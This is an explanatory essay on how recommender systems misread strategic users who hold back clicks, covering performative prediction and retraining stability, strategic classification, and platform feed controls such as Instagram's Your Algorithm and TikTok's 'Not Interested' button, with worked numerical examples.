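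An app could create such variation by telling a random group of users that their clicks over the next hour won't affect their recommendations. The videos and the users' tastes would stay the same, but the users would have no reason to hold back. If the man in the false alarm clicks on 60 percent of cooking videos during that hour and 30 percent the rest of the time, his liking is 0.6 and his willingness is normally 0.5. But he has to believe the message, and even then he may stay cautious out of habit, as people did after they stopped training an AI in the ultimatum game experiments. If his willingness rose only to 0.75, he would click on 45 percent, and the company would underestimate his liking.

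A second signal could also work. Suppose he watches 60 percent of cooking videos to the end, whether or not he clicks on them. If he isn't manipulating his watch time, this directly measures how much he likes them. But Cen and colleagues warn that once users learn that a platform has switched to tracking dwell time, they may start to manipulate that too. The platform would then have two equations with three unknowns, so it still couldn't work out how much he likes cooking videos.

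Watching the same people under two policies can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this reveals how much people value each action, up to a constant, if the two environments respond differently enough to what people do. The analyst also has to know what people expect in each environment. Social media users' theories about the algorithm often contradict each other, so it is a bad idea to assume, as economists often do, that their expectations are correct.

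Researchers can also infer people's beliefs when they already know what those people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players. Because the players presumably want to win each game, the researchers could estimate how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Nobody knows with nearly as much certainty what a person scrolling through a feed wants.

Beliefs are hard to infer from ordinary choices because a strong belief can look like a strong preference. A viewer who skips cat videos may be sure that a click would flood her feed with them, or she may think a flood is unlikely but hate the idea. If a flood would be 10 times as bad for her as watching one video is good, she should skip the video whenever she thinks the chance of a flood is above 10 percent. If it would be only twice as bad, the chance has to be above 50 percent. In *Belief identification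 by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proposes asking instead about a related event, chosen so that the person has no stake in it once the original question is settled.

With enough of this information, a company could in principle model what each user wants and calculate how they would respond to any policy. Cen and colleagues think this might work in simple settings but would be very difficult on social media, because users differ a lot, can respond in many ways, and could see any of an enormous number of feeds.

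### Why optimization makes the errors worse

A company usually searches for the policy with the best forecast rather than checking just one policy, and this search favors policies whose forecasts are too optimistic.

Suppose 100 policies are all truly worth 5, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 7.5 but will deliver only 5. With ten policies, the highest estimate would be about 6.5. The more policies the company compares, the more it will overestimate the best-looking one on average, and reinforcement learning can try a huge number of them.

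The errors caused by strategic users are worse than random errors because the search for a good policy favors the policies for which the model is least accurate. If the model assumes that people will click as they always have, a policy that reacts strongly to every click scores very well, because the simulated users keep clicking honestly and their clicks quickly reveal what they like. But real users would have the most reason to be careful with such a policy, since a single click could fill their feeds with similar content, so their behavior would differ most from what the model predicts.

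The penalty for changing people's preferences might not stop this. Suppose several old policies pushed gambling videos, which made people like gambling more but also made them more careful about clicking, as in the missed shift. A model trained on logs from those policies would predict that pushing gambling videos doesn't change anyone's preferences. The search could then choose a policy without any penalty, however heavily it pushed these videos.

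The simulations by Carroll and colleagues show a mild version of the problem, even though their simulated people weren't strategic. The best policy for engagement, trained directly on the simulated people, had a true score of 7.49, but the learned model estimated it at only 5.58. A policy trained on the learned model had an estimated score of 6.49 and a true score of 6.40. That estimate was accurate, but training missed the better policy because the learned model underestimated that policy's score.

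The model was much further off about how that policy changed people. It estimated a total of 7.17, counting the items' value to people's initial preferences and to the preferences they would have had with random items. The true total was 3.36. For the policy trained on the learned model with the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The penalty may have helped by keeping people close to how they behave with random recommendations, which were common in the logs. The model also ranked the policies correctly, so the company could have used it to choose the right one. The simulation didn't include people who adapt to the policy, so we don't know whether this would still be true with them.

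Logs can also mislead when the old policy rarely showed people something they would have liked. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. In a randomized experiment, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

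Luo and colleagues think that many viewers had always liked celebrity videos, but the old policy had shown them too few to reveal this. Once the campaign supplied the data, the recommender learned to show those viewers more. The rise in use alone can't prove this, since the campaign could also have made people fonder of celebrities, but they argue that detailed changes in what people watched fit their explanation better. In either case, logs from before the campaign would have been a poor basis for predicting what happened.

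### When an old model still works

Carroll and colleagues recognize that their network has to make predictions about policies it has never seen. They are hopeful that it can if the logs come from many different policies, which they think is likely in practice. Their hope is reasonable if users had time to adapt to each policy and the new one isn't too different from those in the logs. The network could then learn that people click more cautiously when a feed is more responsive.

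Some evidence for this comes from Google. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how people become more or less willing to click on search ads depending on the ads they have seen before. The paper's models could predict this effect for many changes to the number and ranking of ads, but the effect of changes to the look of the page was much harder to predict. The models also had very little data to learn from, because each data point was a separate study that usually took about three months.

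Most logs are less useful than these long studies. A company may try dozens of policies a year, but often on a small share of users and for only a few days each. These users have little time to notice a new policy, so they act on what they believe about the app in general. The logs then cover many policies but only one belief, so the network can't learn what happens when that belief changes.

Even ideal logs would mainly improve click predictions. If every policy that pushes gambling videos makes people both fonder of gambling and more cautious, a network could learn to predict their click rates perfectly and still be wrong about their preferences. This might not matter to a company that only wants to predict clicks, but the safe-shift penalty is meant to detect changes in preferences.

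Another reply is that most users won't notice a new policy. If so, their belief stays at b_old and the forecast still holds, even if they are highly strategic. Gardete and Santos made this argument about the used-car site, and it should hold for many technical changes, such as a faster ranking program or a slightly better guess at which videos are popular. If users were already holding back clicks, the estimates of liking may still be too low, but they will change in the right direction. With willingness fixed at 0.5, a rise in liking from 0.6 to 0.9 appears as a rise in clicks from 0.3 to 0.45. The model underestimates the absolute change but gets the 50% relative increase right.

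The reply is weaker for changes in how the feed responds to clicks, because users can notice those changes in their own feeds. Most of the Facebook users who knew about the algorithm in 2015 had discovered it that way. Rumors can also change users' beliefs. Cen and colleagues proved that when users know the policy, even a tiny change to it can make a forecast badly wrong in the worst case.

A third reply is that people adapt slowly, so an old model stays accurate for a while. Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click on ads changed quickly at first and then more slowly, following a roughly exponential curve toward a new level. If the first half of such a change takes 30 days, only 15 percent of it happens in the first week, and a forecast that ignores it may be good enough. But 88 percent of it happens within 90 days.

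A short test would also miss most of the change, which can be expensive. *Focus on the Long-Term*, where Hohnhold and colleagues first reported this work, found that people learn to ignore ads after seeing ones that are irrelevant or lead to bad pages. A test of a few days may show that more ads bring in more money, because people haven't learned to ignore them yet. After measuring the long-term effects, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

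To measure these effects, Google compared people who had been seeing a new set of ads for weeks with people who saw it for just one day. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so any difference between them had to come from what they had seen before. This is a good way to detect that users have changed, but it can't show whether their tastes or their tactics changed, since either could make them click less on the same ads.

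For forecasting preferences, how quickly users work out a new policy relative to how quickly their tastes change matters more than how fast they adapt overall. If users work out the policy within days but their tastes take months to change, a company could ignore the first week of data and treat later changes in clicks as changes in taste. If tastes change first, the early data are more useful. The two changes are hard to tell apart when they happen over the same few weeks, as they might if a video app slowly makes someone fonder of gambling while he learns what his clicks do.

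## Whether retraining solves the problem

A model fitted to old logs goes out of date when users adapt to a new policy. The usual remedy is *retraining*, or fitting the model again on data collected while the previous version was deployed. If users then respond to the new version, the company has to retrain again. The cycle could go on forever or settle on a model that needs no further changes.

Even if retraining settles on a stable model, it comes too late for a company that wants to know before release how a new recommender will change people. If the recommender makes people fonder of gambling, the company will have data showing this only after it has happened. Retraining might still keep a model accurate once it is in use.

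### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies this loop mathematically. It calls a prediction *performative* if the prediction influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the numbers that define a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce when the company deploys it. The function D, called the *distribution map*, covers any reason people might have for responding to the model.

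Suppose a viewer enjoys 30 percent of the cooking videos an app offers her. The app's model is a single number p, the share of these videos it predicts she will click on. The higher p is, the more cooking videos the app adds after each click, so she becomes more careful about clicking and the share she clicks on is 0.3 − 0.5p.

Retraining replaces p with the click rate the app has just observed. If the app first predicts 30 percent, she clicks on 15 percent. It then predicts 15 percent, and she relaxes and clicks on 22.5 percent. The next click rate is about 19 percent, and the predictions approach 20 percent. When the app predicts 20 percent, she clicks on 20 percent.

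This prediction is *performatively stable*, because it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error after people had responded to it. In symbols,

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ)

A stable model only has to perform better than other models on the data it produced itself. But to find the optimal model, the company would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

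If the app measures loss by squared error, the optimal prediction for this viewer is 27.5 percent. This prediction is too high, since she then clicks on only about 16 percent of cooking videos. But its average squared error is 0.149, compared with 0.160 for the stable prediction, because exaggerating her interest makes her click less, and rare clicks are easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to reduce a model's error. *Learning* means fitting people's current behavior better, and *steering* means moving their behavior to where it is easier to predict. Raising the prediction from 20 to 27.5 percent would add about 0.006 to the error if the viewer kept behaving as before, but her change in behavior lowers it by about 0.017. A performatively optimal model therefore isn't necessarily good for users, because it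 may be accurate partly by having made them more predictable.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart.
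- γ measures the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit.
- m limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.

If ε < γ/m, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds,

distance from the stable model ≤ (εm/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

For the cautious viewer, ε is 0.5 and γ equals m, so each round halves the distance. The prediction starts 10 points too high, then is 5 points too low, then 2.5 points too high, and so on.

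The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most εmd. The lowest point of a sharply curved loss can't move far when its slope changes a little, so the two retrained models are at most εmd/γ apart. If εm/γ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model.

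Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model is close to every optimal one when ε is small and γ is large, provided the loss doesn't change too sharply with the data. If users barely respond to the model, retraining works well and the model does little to steer them.

### When people respond too strongly

Suppose the viewer is more sensitive and clicks on a share 0.3 − p, where p is the share the app predicts. If the app first predicts 30 percent, she stops clicking. It then predicts 0 percent, and she goes back to clicking on everything she enjoys. The predictions alternate between 30 and 0 percent forever, although a prediction of 15 percent would be stable.

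In other cases, no stable model exists. For example, a school might give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50 percent. If everyone who gets help graduates and everyone else drops out, any prediction is wrong. Real systems have milder versions of this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that graduation rates jump at the cutoff for help.

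The theorem also requires the loss to be curved. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining jumps between two extremes no matter how weakly people respond. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once εm/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution method.

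Farina and Perdomo avoid these difficulties by having the company choose at random among the models it has produced so far. The company trains each new model on the data from all earlier rounds, which also let the simulated payment rule in the Kenyan study settle. On the data this mixture generates, no single model would have done better on average by more than an amount that shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. The proof requires a suitable loss but assumes nothing about how people respond.

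For the sensitive viewer, the first two click rates, 0 and 30 percent, average 15 percent, which is the stable prediction. In the school example, the models' predictions approach 50 percent. Farina and Perdomo think this helps explain why common training methods don't usually cause runaway feedback loops. But they point out that, in the worst case, a stable solution can have the highest loss of any model after people respond.

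### Finding a stable signal

A platform's predictions can be the main influence on what people do. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that retraining can still recover something useful if part of people's behavior doesn't depend on the model. He calls this part the *stable signal*.

His example is an app that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality. But the app displays videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them for longer, so its predictions also affect watch time:

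average watch time = a × signal + b × prediction

where a is the strength of the signal and b is the strength of the model's influence. If the app retrains to minimize squared error, each new prediction equals the average watch time under the previous one.

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 1.5. Each new prediction is then 0.2 times the signal plus 1.5 times the previous prediction, so the predictions grow without limit. To prevent this, the app can add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the square of the prediction. This changes the update to

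new prediction = (a × signal + b × old prediction) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, each new prediction is 0.1 times the signal plus 0.75 times the previous prediction. The table shows the predictions as multiples of the signal, starting from zero.

| Times retrained | No penalty | Penalty λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Eventually | grows without limit | 0.40 |

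In general, the predictions converge to a/(1 + λ − b) times the signal, as long as b is between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ. Here that gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Penalties like this usually stop a model from fitting random noise, but here it weakens the feedback loop.

The final predictions are half the actual watch time. When the app predicts 0.4 times the signal, people watch for 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the signal. But the order is right, since a video with a stronger signal always gets a higher prediction. This may be enough for an app that only needs to rank videos. Hardt also proves that such an app can recover the right order for any b that isn't negative, however large, by rescaling its predictions to a fixed size after each round instead of using a penalty.

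A stable model also exists without the penalty, but it ranks videos backwards. It predicts −0.4 times the signal, where zero stands for an average video. The app ranks the best videos lowest, so people watch them less than average, and every prediction is correct (0.2 − 1.5 × 0.4 = −0.4). Retraining wouldn't reach this model unless it started there, but a company that checked only whether the model fitted its own data would see nothing wrong.

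Hardt's result depends on the model influencing every video equally. If the influence varies, the ranking can be wrong even with a penalty. Suppose one video has a signal part (a times the signal) of 0.2 and an influence of 1.5, and another has a signal part of 0.15 and an influence of 1.7. With λ = 1, their predictions converge to 0.4 and 0.5, so the video with the smaller signal part ranks higher.

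The stable signal is whatever part of behavior stays the same when the model changes, so it doesn't necessarily reflect quality. If people click on misleading thumbnails or avoid embarrassing videos under every version of the app, those habits are part of the signal.

### What the history of retraining reveals

Hardt shows that a company can work out the model's influence from three successive models. The app's first three predictions for the cautious viewer, who fits his formula, were 30, 15 and 22.5 percent, so a fall of 15 points led to a rise of 7.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the model's influence, −0.5. The part of her behavior that doesn't depend on the model is then 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is the share of cooking videos she enjoys.

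So the sequence of models contains information that the final one doesn't. At the stable point, the app records only a click rate of 20 percent, which isn't enough to determine how much of that rate reflects caution. While the predictions were still changing, the app recorded how she reacted to different ones.

This method works only if the user's tastes stay the same, she responds fully before each retraining, and her response is linear. Hardt notes that the calculation breaks down if the signal or the influence changes between rounds. A change in her tastes would cause this, so the method is least reliable when a company most needs it to detect a shift in preferences. The method recovers how often she would click if the app predicted no interest at all, which equals the share of items she enjoys only if she has no other reason to hold back.

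### Settling on a worse model

Retraining can also stop too early. In the earlier lending example, only applicants who start with a score of 50 or more will repay, and anyone can raise their score by up to ten points. With a cutoff of 60, the lender makes no mistakes. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 50 and retrains after each round, using whole-number cutoffs.

At a cutoff of 50, everyone who started between 40 and 50 moves up to 50, gets a loan and defaults. The new data show that people who score exactly 50 don't repay, so the lender raises the cutoff to 51. Applicants then move up to 51, and the lender raises the cutoff again.

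The cutoff stops rising at 55. The applicants bunched there started with scores between 45 and 55, so half of them repay. Raising the cutoff to 56 would appear to reject as many good borrowers as bad ones, along with some applicants who scored 55 to begin with. The lender keeps a rule that gets 5 percent of decisions wrong, because its data can't show that applicants would behave differently if the cutoff were 60.

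Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculate the loss from settling on a stable model in a simple case. They assume that raising the model's prediction by one unit raises the average outcome by u and its spread by v. The stable model's loss is then larger than the optimal model's by a factor of

1 + v²/(1 − u)²

If u and v are both 0.5, the stable model has twice the loss. If v is zero, the two models are the same. Retraining adjusts to the change in the average but doesn't account for how a different prediction would make behavior less variable.

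They also show that retraining on a fixed number of observations never fully settles, because the random error in each sample affects the next model and therefore the next sample. If the app retrained on 100 cooking videos at a time, its prediction for the cautious viewer would keep fluctuating around 20 percent, typically by four or five percentage points.

Kabra and Patel prove that suitable penalties can fix both problems. Penalizing large changes from one model to the next, and increasing the penalty with each retraining, makes the predictions settle. Penalizing the size of the prediction can move the stable model to the optimal one, but the company needs to know how people respond to set this penalty, and it usually doesn't.

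### When people take time to respond

These results mostly assume that people finish responding before the next retraining. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the data depend on both people's previous behavior and the current model. Loan applicants, for example, start from whatever they did to satisfy the bank's last rule, and some groups hear about a new rule later than others.

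Retraining can be less stable when users' behavior depends on their past behavior as well as on the model. In one example, each unit of change in the model moves next month's behavior by ε, and each unit of change in this month's behavior moves it by another ε. Retraining would converge for any ε below 1 without this memory, but with it ε has to be below 0.5 because the effects accumulate. If ε is 0.6, a one-unit change in the model moves behavior by 0.6 at first but eventually by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5.

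Retraining can also settle more easily when users respond slowly. The app's predictions for the sensitive viewer jumped between 30 and 0 percent because she reacted fully each time. If her click rate moved only halfway toward its new level in each round, the app would reach the stable prediction of 15 percent almost immediately.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a company could keep each model in place until behavior settles before retraining. In their comparison, where some groups respond later than others, this approach takes about as many rounds to converge as retraining every round, but requires fewer retrainings.

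A company that retrains often may also mistake slow adaptation for stability. If users take months to work out a new policy and the company retrains weekly, each model will differ little from the last even though users are still adapting.

Behavior also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as holidays or new users. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share w of the data drifts independently and only the rest responds to the model. This relaxes the condition for convergence to ε(1 − w) < γ/m. If half the data don't respond, the other half can respond twice as strongly and still meet the condition. But the stable model moves with the outside drift. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining is limited by how far the stable model moves over time. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but can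 do badly when they change fast.

A company has to vary its predictions to tell whether they are causing the drift. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out that standard drift detection methods don't distinguish between causes. Their alternative assigns predictions to groups of cases regardless of the evidence and swaps them at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets a favorable prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. The method worked well in simulations, although it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs where predictions did not cause drift. It also gives some people predictions that the company has no reason to believe.

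### Who adapts faster

Strategic classification assumes that the company publishes a rule and people then respond to it. But *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on who adapts faster.

If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers have time to find messages that get past it, so the provider should choose a filter that will still work after they adapt. If the provider instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers effectively move first and the filter responds. The current filter hardly matters to them, so they do best by choosing messages that will lead the retrained filter to let them through.

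Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

This arrangement can be better for both sides. In one of their examples, a company predicts an outcome from a feature that people can raise by up to 2 units, and people want high predictions. If the company moves first, it expects everyone to raise the feature by 2 and gives it a weight of only 0.2, so people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people move first, they raise the feature by only 1, because a larger change would make the company trust it less. The company gives it a weight of 0.5, so people gain 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the company's avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

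The size of this benefit comes partly from a restriction in the example. Everyone raises the feature by the same amount, which a real company might notice and subtract. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in another setting, where only people with the unfavorable true outcome can change their features, neither side does worse when people move first.

The result matters for recommenders because a feed can react to a click within minutes, while users may take days or weeks to change their habits. The viewer who skips a cat video chooses her behavior based on how the system will respond, as the spammers and the drivers do. Faster updates might keep a model's predictions closer to current behavior, but they also give users more reason to think about what each click will do.

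### What a stable model shows about preferences

A company can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to new data and seeing whether it does any better. If it doesn't, the old model predicts people's behavior as well as any model of its type can under the current system. But accurate prediction isn't enough to tell what people want, as the table shows with three viewers who each click on 20 percent of cooking videos, exactly as the app predicts.

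| | Click rate when the app predicts p | Click rate if the app predicted no interest | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious viewer | 0.3 − 0.5p | 30% | 20% |
| Unaffected viewer | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Influenced viewer | 0.1 + 0.5p | 10% | 20% |

The cautious viewer enjoys 30 percent of the videos but clicks on only 20 percent. The unaffected viewer clicks on the 20 percent she enjoys. The influenced viewer originally enjoyed only 10 percent, but she grew to like more cooking videos after the app promoted them. More data from the stable system would confirm the prediction of 20 percent for all three, and a company that read clicks as preferences would conclude that the viewers had the same tastes and that no one's tastes had changed. Both errors described in the last section, missing a real change in what a viewer likes and mistaking caution for such a change, could persist at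 a stable point.

The app's earlier predictions could help tell these viewers apart, since their click rates respond differently when p changes. But a click rate that rises with p could also mean that the viewer's tastes haven't changed and she just clicks whatever is at the top of the screen.

For some people, more than one model is also stable. Suppose an app puts a type of video on a viewer's home screen only if it predicts that she will click on more than half of them. She clicks on 70 percent when they are on the home screen and 30 percent when she has to look for them. Predictions of 30 and 70 percent are both stable, and which one the app settles on depends on its initial prediction. Neither simply measures her interest, because the difference between them comes from the app's decision about where to put the videos.

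Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a company sees never contradict its model. If the app stopped adjusting its feed in response to clicks, the cautious viewer would click on 30 percent of cooking videos instead of 20, and the model would be wrong from the first day even though it had passed every test.

Retraining Carroll and colleagues' model of preference change has the same limitation, because the retrained model would still use the same choice model to infer preferences from the new logs.

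## Designs that reduce or allow for strategic behavior

Retraining keeps a model's predictions close to what people currently do, but it doesn't remove any reasons they have for holding back clicks. A company could instead redesign the system so that people have less reason to be strategic, or collect data that show how strategic they are.

### Making honest clicks the best choice

Cen and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm *κ-trustworthy* for a user if the user can't do better in the long run by being strategic than by being naive, and if the naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ. Without the second condition, an algorithm that recommended only videos everyone hates would qualify, because no tactic would improve the feed. When both conditions hold, users lose nothing in the long run by clicking on what they like, and the platform can treat its data as if the exogeneity assumption were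 true.

The definition protects the platform's data, but it protects the user only if κ is high enough. In the same paper's example, the horror fan at first does best by avoiding comedies, so the platform isn't trustworthy. Once the engineer adds the user model that describes him exactly, honest clicking becomes his best strategy, and the platform is trustworthy for any κ up to 0.5. But he then likes only 50 percent of his recommendations, down from 59.

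Cen and colleagues give three reasons people become strategic. The platform's user models may not fit them, their moods may change in ways the platform can't see, or the algorithm may respond badly to honest behavior, for example by flooding a feed after one click. They recommend offering several algorithms and an easy way to complain, but they don't test these ideas.

A platform can let users choose among several feeds, as Twitter did with its personalized, chronological and trending feeds. Someone in the mood for junk could pick a feed that suited that mood, so the platform didn't have to guess. Having a choice also can't leave a user worse off than having only one of the feeds. But it doesn't guarantee that users do best by clicking on whatever they want to see. If clicks in the chronological feed still train the personalized one, a viewer who skips cat videos to avoid being shown too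 many has the same reason to skip them in both.

Some platforms now offer this kind of choice. According to Meta's *User Control*, Facebook users can switch to a feed of updates from friends, and Threads users can build feeds around topics or people. In December 2026, Instagram began letting teenagers in the United States opt out of its algorithm as part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). The people who opt out may well be those who were resisting the algorithm most, so comparing their clicks with everyone else's wouldn't show how the algorithm affects behavior.

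### Three changes for minority users

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes to the game in which minority users avoid mainstream videos so that the platform won't mistake them for majority users. Each change has a drawback, which the earlier example can illustrate. In that example, a minority user who skips the mainstream videos gets a total of 2.10.

The platform could assume that the minority is larger than it looks, for instance by adding copies of minority users' records to its training data. With enough extra weight, it would recommend minority videos to people who watched only mainstream ones. Minority users could then watch mainstream videos and still get minority recommendations, which would raise their total to 0.60 + 1.80 = 2.40. But about 19 percent of majority users also watch only mainstream videos during the short trial, and they would get recommendations they never like.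 The average majority user would lose about 0.37, more than the 0.30 that each minority user gains, and there are more majority users. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that total welfare may fall.

The second proposal is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises users that it will ignore what they do with certain videos, such as mainstream ones. If it assumes that someone who has watched only those videos belongs to the minority, honest minority users again get 2.40. If it assumes she belongs to the majority, they get only about 1.07, because they have a 26 percent chance of watching a minority video during the trial. They would have done better with their old tactics under the old system. With a trial ten times as long, the platform would recognize an honest minority user 95 percent of the time.

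The third proposal is to change the videos in the trial. Everybody likes mainstream videos, so the platform learns little from who watches them. If the platform replaced them with equal numbers of majority and minority videos, the chance that an honest minority user watches a minority video would rise from 26 to 36 percent, but her enjoyment of the trial would fall from 0.60 to 0.45.

Haupt and colleagues also suggest that platforms can take likes, follows and "see less" buttons at face value, because users don't have to give up anything they enjoy to press them. This suggestion seems too optimistic.

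Listeners in the music experiment manipulated their likes. A like is often closer to a request than a report of enjoyment, so it may be better to let people make the request directly.

### Letting users say what they want

Several platforms added controls of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", which shows people a summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in what they want more or less of. The feature began with short videos in December 2025 and reached the whole app by June 2026. However, people can't use it to see more posts from accounts they follow, according to the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026).

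Threads users had been writing joke posts that asked the algorithm for better recommendations, according to Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature*. Meta then turned these requests into a working feature, described in its *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A public post starting with "Dear Algo" now adjusts the writer's feed for three days, and other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

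*CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a similar tool that adds written requests to an ordinary recommender. A large language model judges whether someone who made a given request would like a given item, and a smaller model learns to imitate those judgments. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) notes that commercial news services often ask readers to declare their interests, but it found no news recommendation research that used the answers as a signal of preference.

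A direct channel could help the viewer who skips cat videos. She could ask for an occasional cat video without clicking on one, and she could click more freely if she knew she could ask for fewer afterwards. Both benefits depend on whether the platform acts on what she types.

### Whether the controls change the feed

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system behind Your Algorithm and reports Meta's own measurements. A language model suggests interests based on a person's recent activity, and the system keeps those with enough support in the person's history. Interests that people add themselves don't need this support. Additions and removals override the system's later guesses until the person changes them, so a few careless clicks shouldn't undo a request.

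On the day people declared new interests, they received a matching video for 79.6 percent of them on average. Meta tested how much the control contributed by randomly assigning users to versions of Instagram with parts of the system removed. Removing all of these parts lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so the control has a large effect, but about half of the requests would have been met without it.

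There is less evidence on removing unwanted topics. In a separate randomized test, a stronger filter reduced their same-day reappearance by 11.8 percent compared with the existing filter. Guo and colleagues don't report how often unwanted topics reappeared under the existing filter.

The system also limits how much a single interest can take over a feed by counting the matching videos a person has recently seen and promoting the topic less as the count rises. A faster, recalibrated version of this counter reduced Meta's measure of flooded feeds by 15.4 percent. This addresses the fear that made the viewer skip the cat video, at least for declared interests.

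Meta also asked 393 people to check the interests it had inferred for them, and they rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Their most common reason for rejecting one (41 percent) was that they had viewed the content without being interested in it. A choice model that treats viewing as liking infers interests that people don't have, and here people could correct them.

People pressed like on 11.55 percent of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.90 percent of other recommendations. But they spent 10 percent less time on the matching videos and skipped them slightly more often. Perhaps people ask for things they would like to be interested in, such as painting, and then watch something else. Or they may press like to confirm the request, whether or not they enjoy the video. This comparison wasn't randomized, so the matching videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

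None of these results show whether people became less strategic. Their clicks still train the ordinary recommender, so they have some reason to be careful. Stated requests can be strategic too, especially public ones. Someone who hides an interest in religion from TikTok, for example, is unlikely to announce it in a post on Threads.

### An audit of TikTok's button

The TikTok users Vera and Ghosh interviewed had little faith in the app's controls. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the "Not Interested" button with automated accounts. They gave one account a viewing history that showed interest in a topic, then copied that history to new accounts so that all the accounts started from the same point.

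The first test used cooking videos, with two accounts per condition and 200 videos per account.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts that used the button ended up with about as many cooking videos as accounts with no history. Fast swiping, which most of Vera and Ghosh's participants relied on, also works, but only about half as well as they might hope. Across 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than fast swiping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

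Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts go back to watching the topic. The topic returned to the feed in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in five of the 15 after using the button. This suits someone whose interest in cooking has revived, but a single evening of watching betting videos could undo the earlier effort of someone trying to avoid them.

The audit suggests that the button works better than the interviewees believed, but it is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. The automated accounts also pressed it on every video they recognized as about the topic, which few people would do. A user who presses it twice, sees another wedding video and gives up may be right that it made no noticeable difference for her.

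### Hiding the signal

A platform could also leave users' incentives alone and measure behavior they don't know it tracks. If people manipulate likes, it could secretly track how long they pause on each post. Cen and colleagues warn that this works only until users find out. Users then trust the platform less, and it has to find another secret signal.

Some TikTok users already know that the app tracks dwell time, so they swipe quickly past unwanted videos. A hidden signal can still be useful for a while, but a company that relies on one has to know when users discover it. Its logs may show only that people seem less interested in everything they swipe past.

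### Hiding the rule

Lenders and employers often keep their decision rules secret to prevent gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who don't know the rule and try to learn it from other people's results. A rule designed for people who respond to the actual rule can do badly when they respond to a mistaken guess. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the extra error that a strategy-robust rule makes when it is secret instead of public, and gives conditions under which it is positive.

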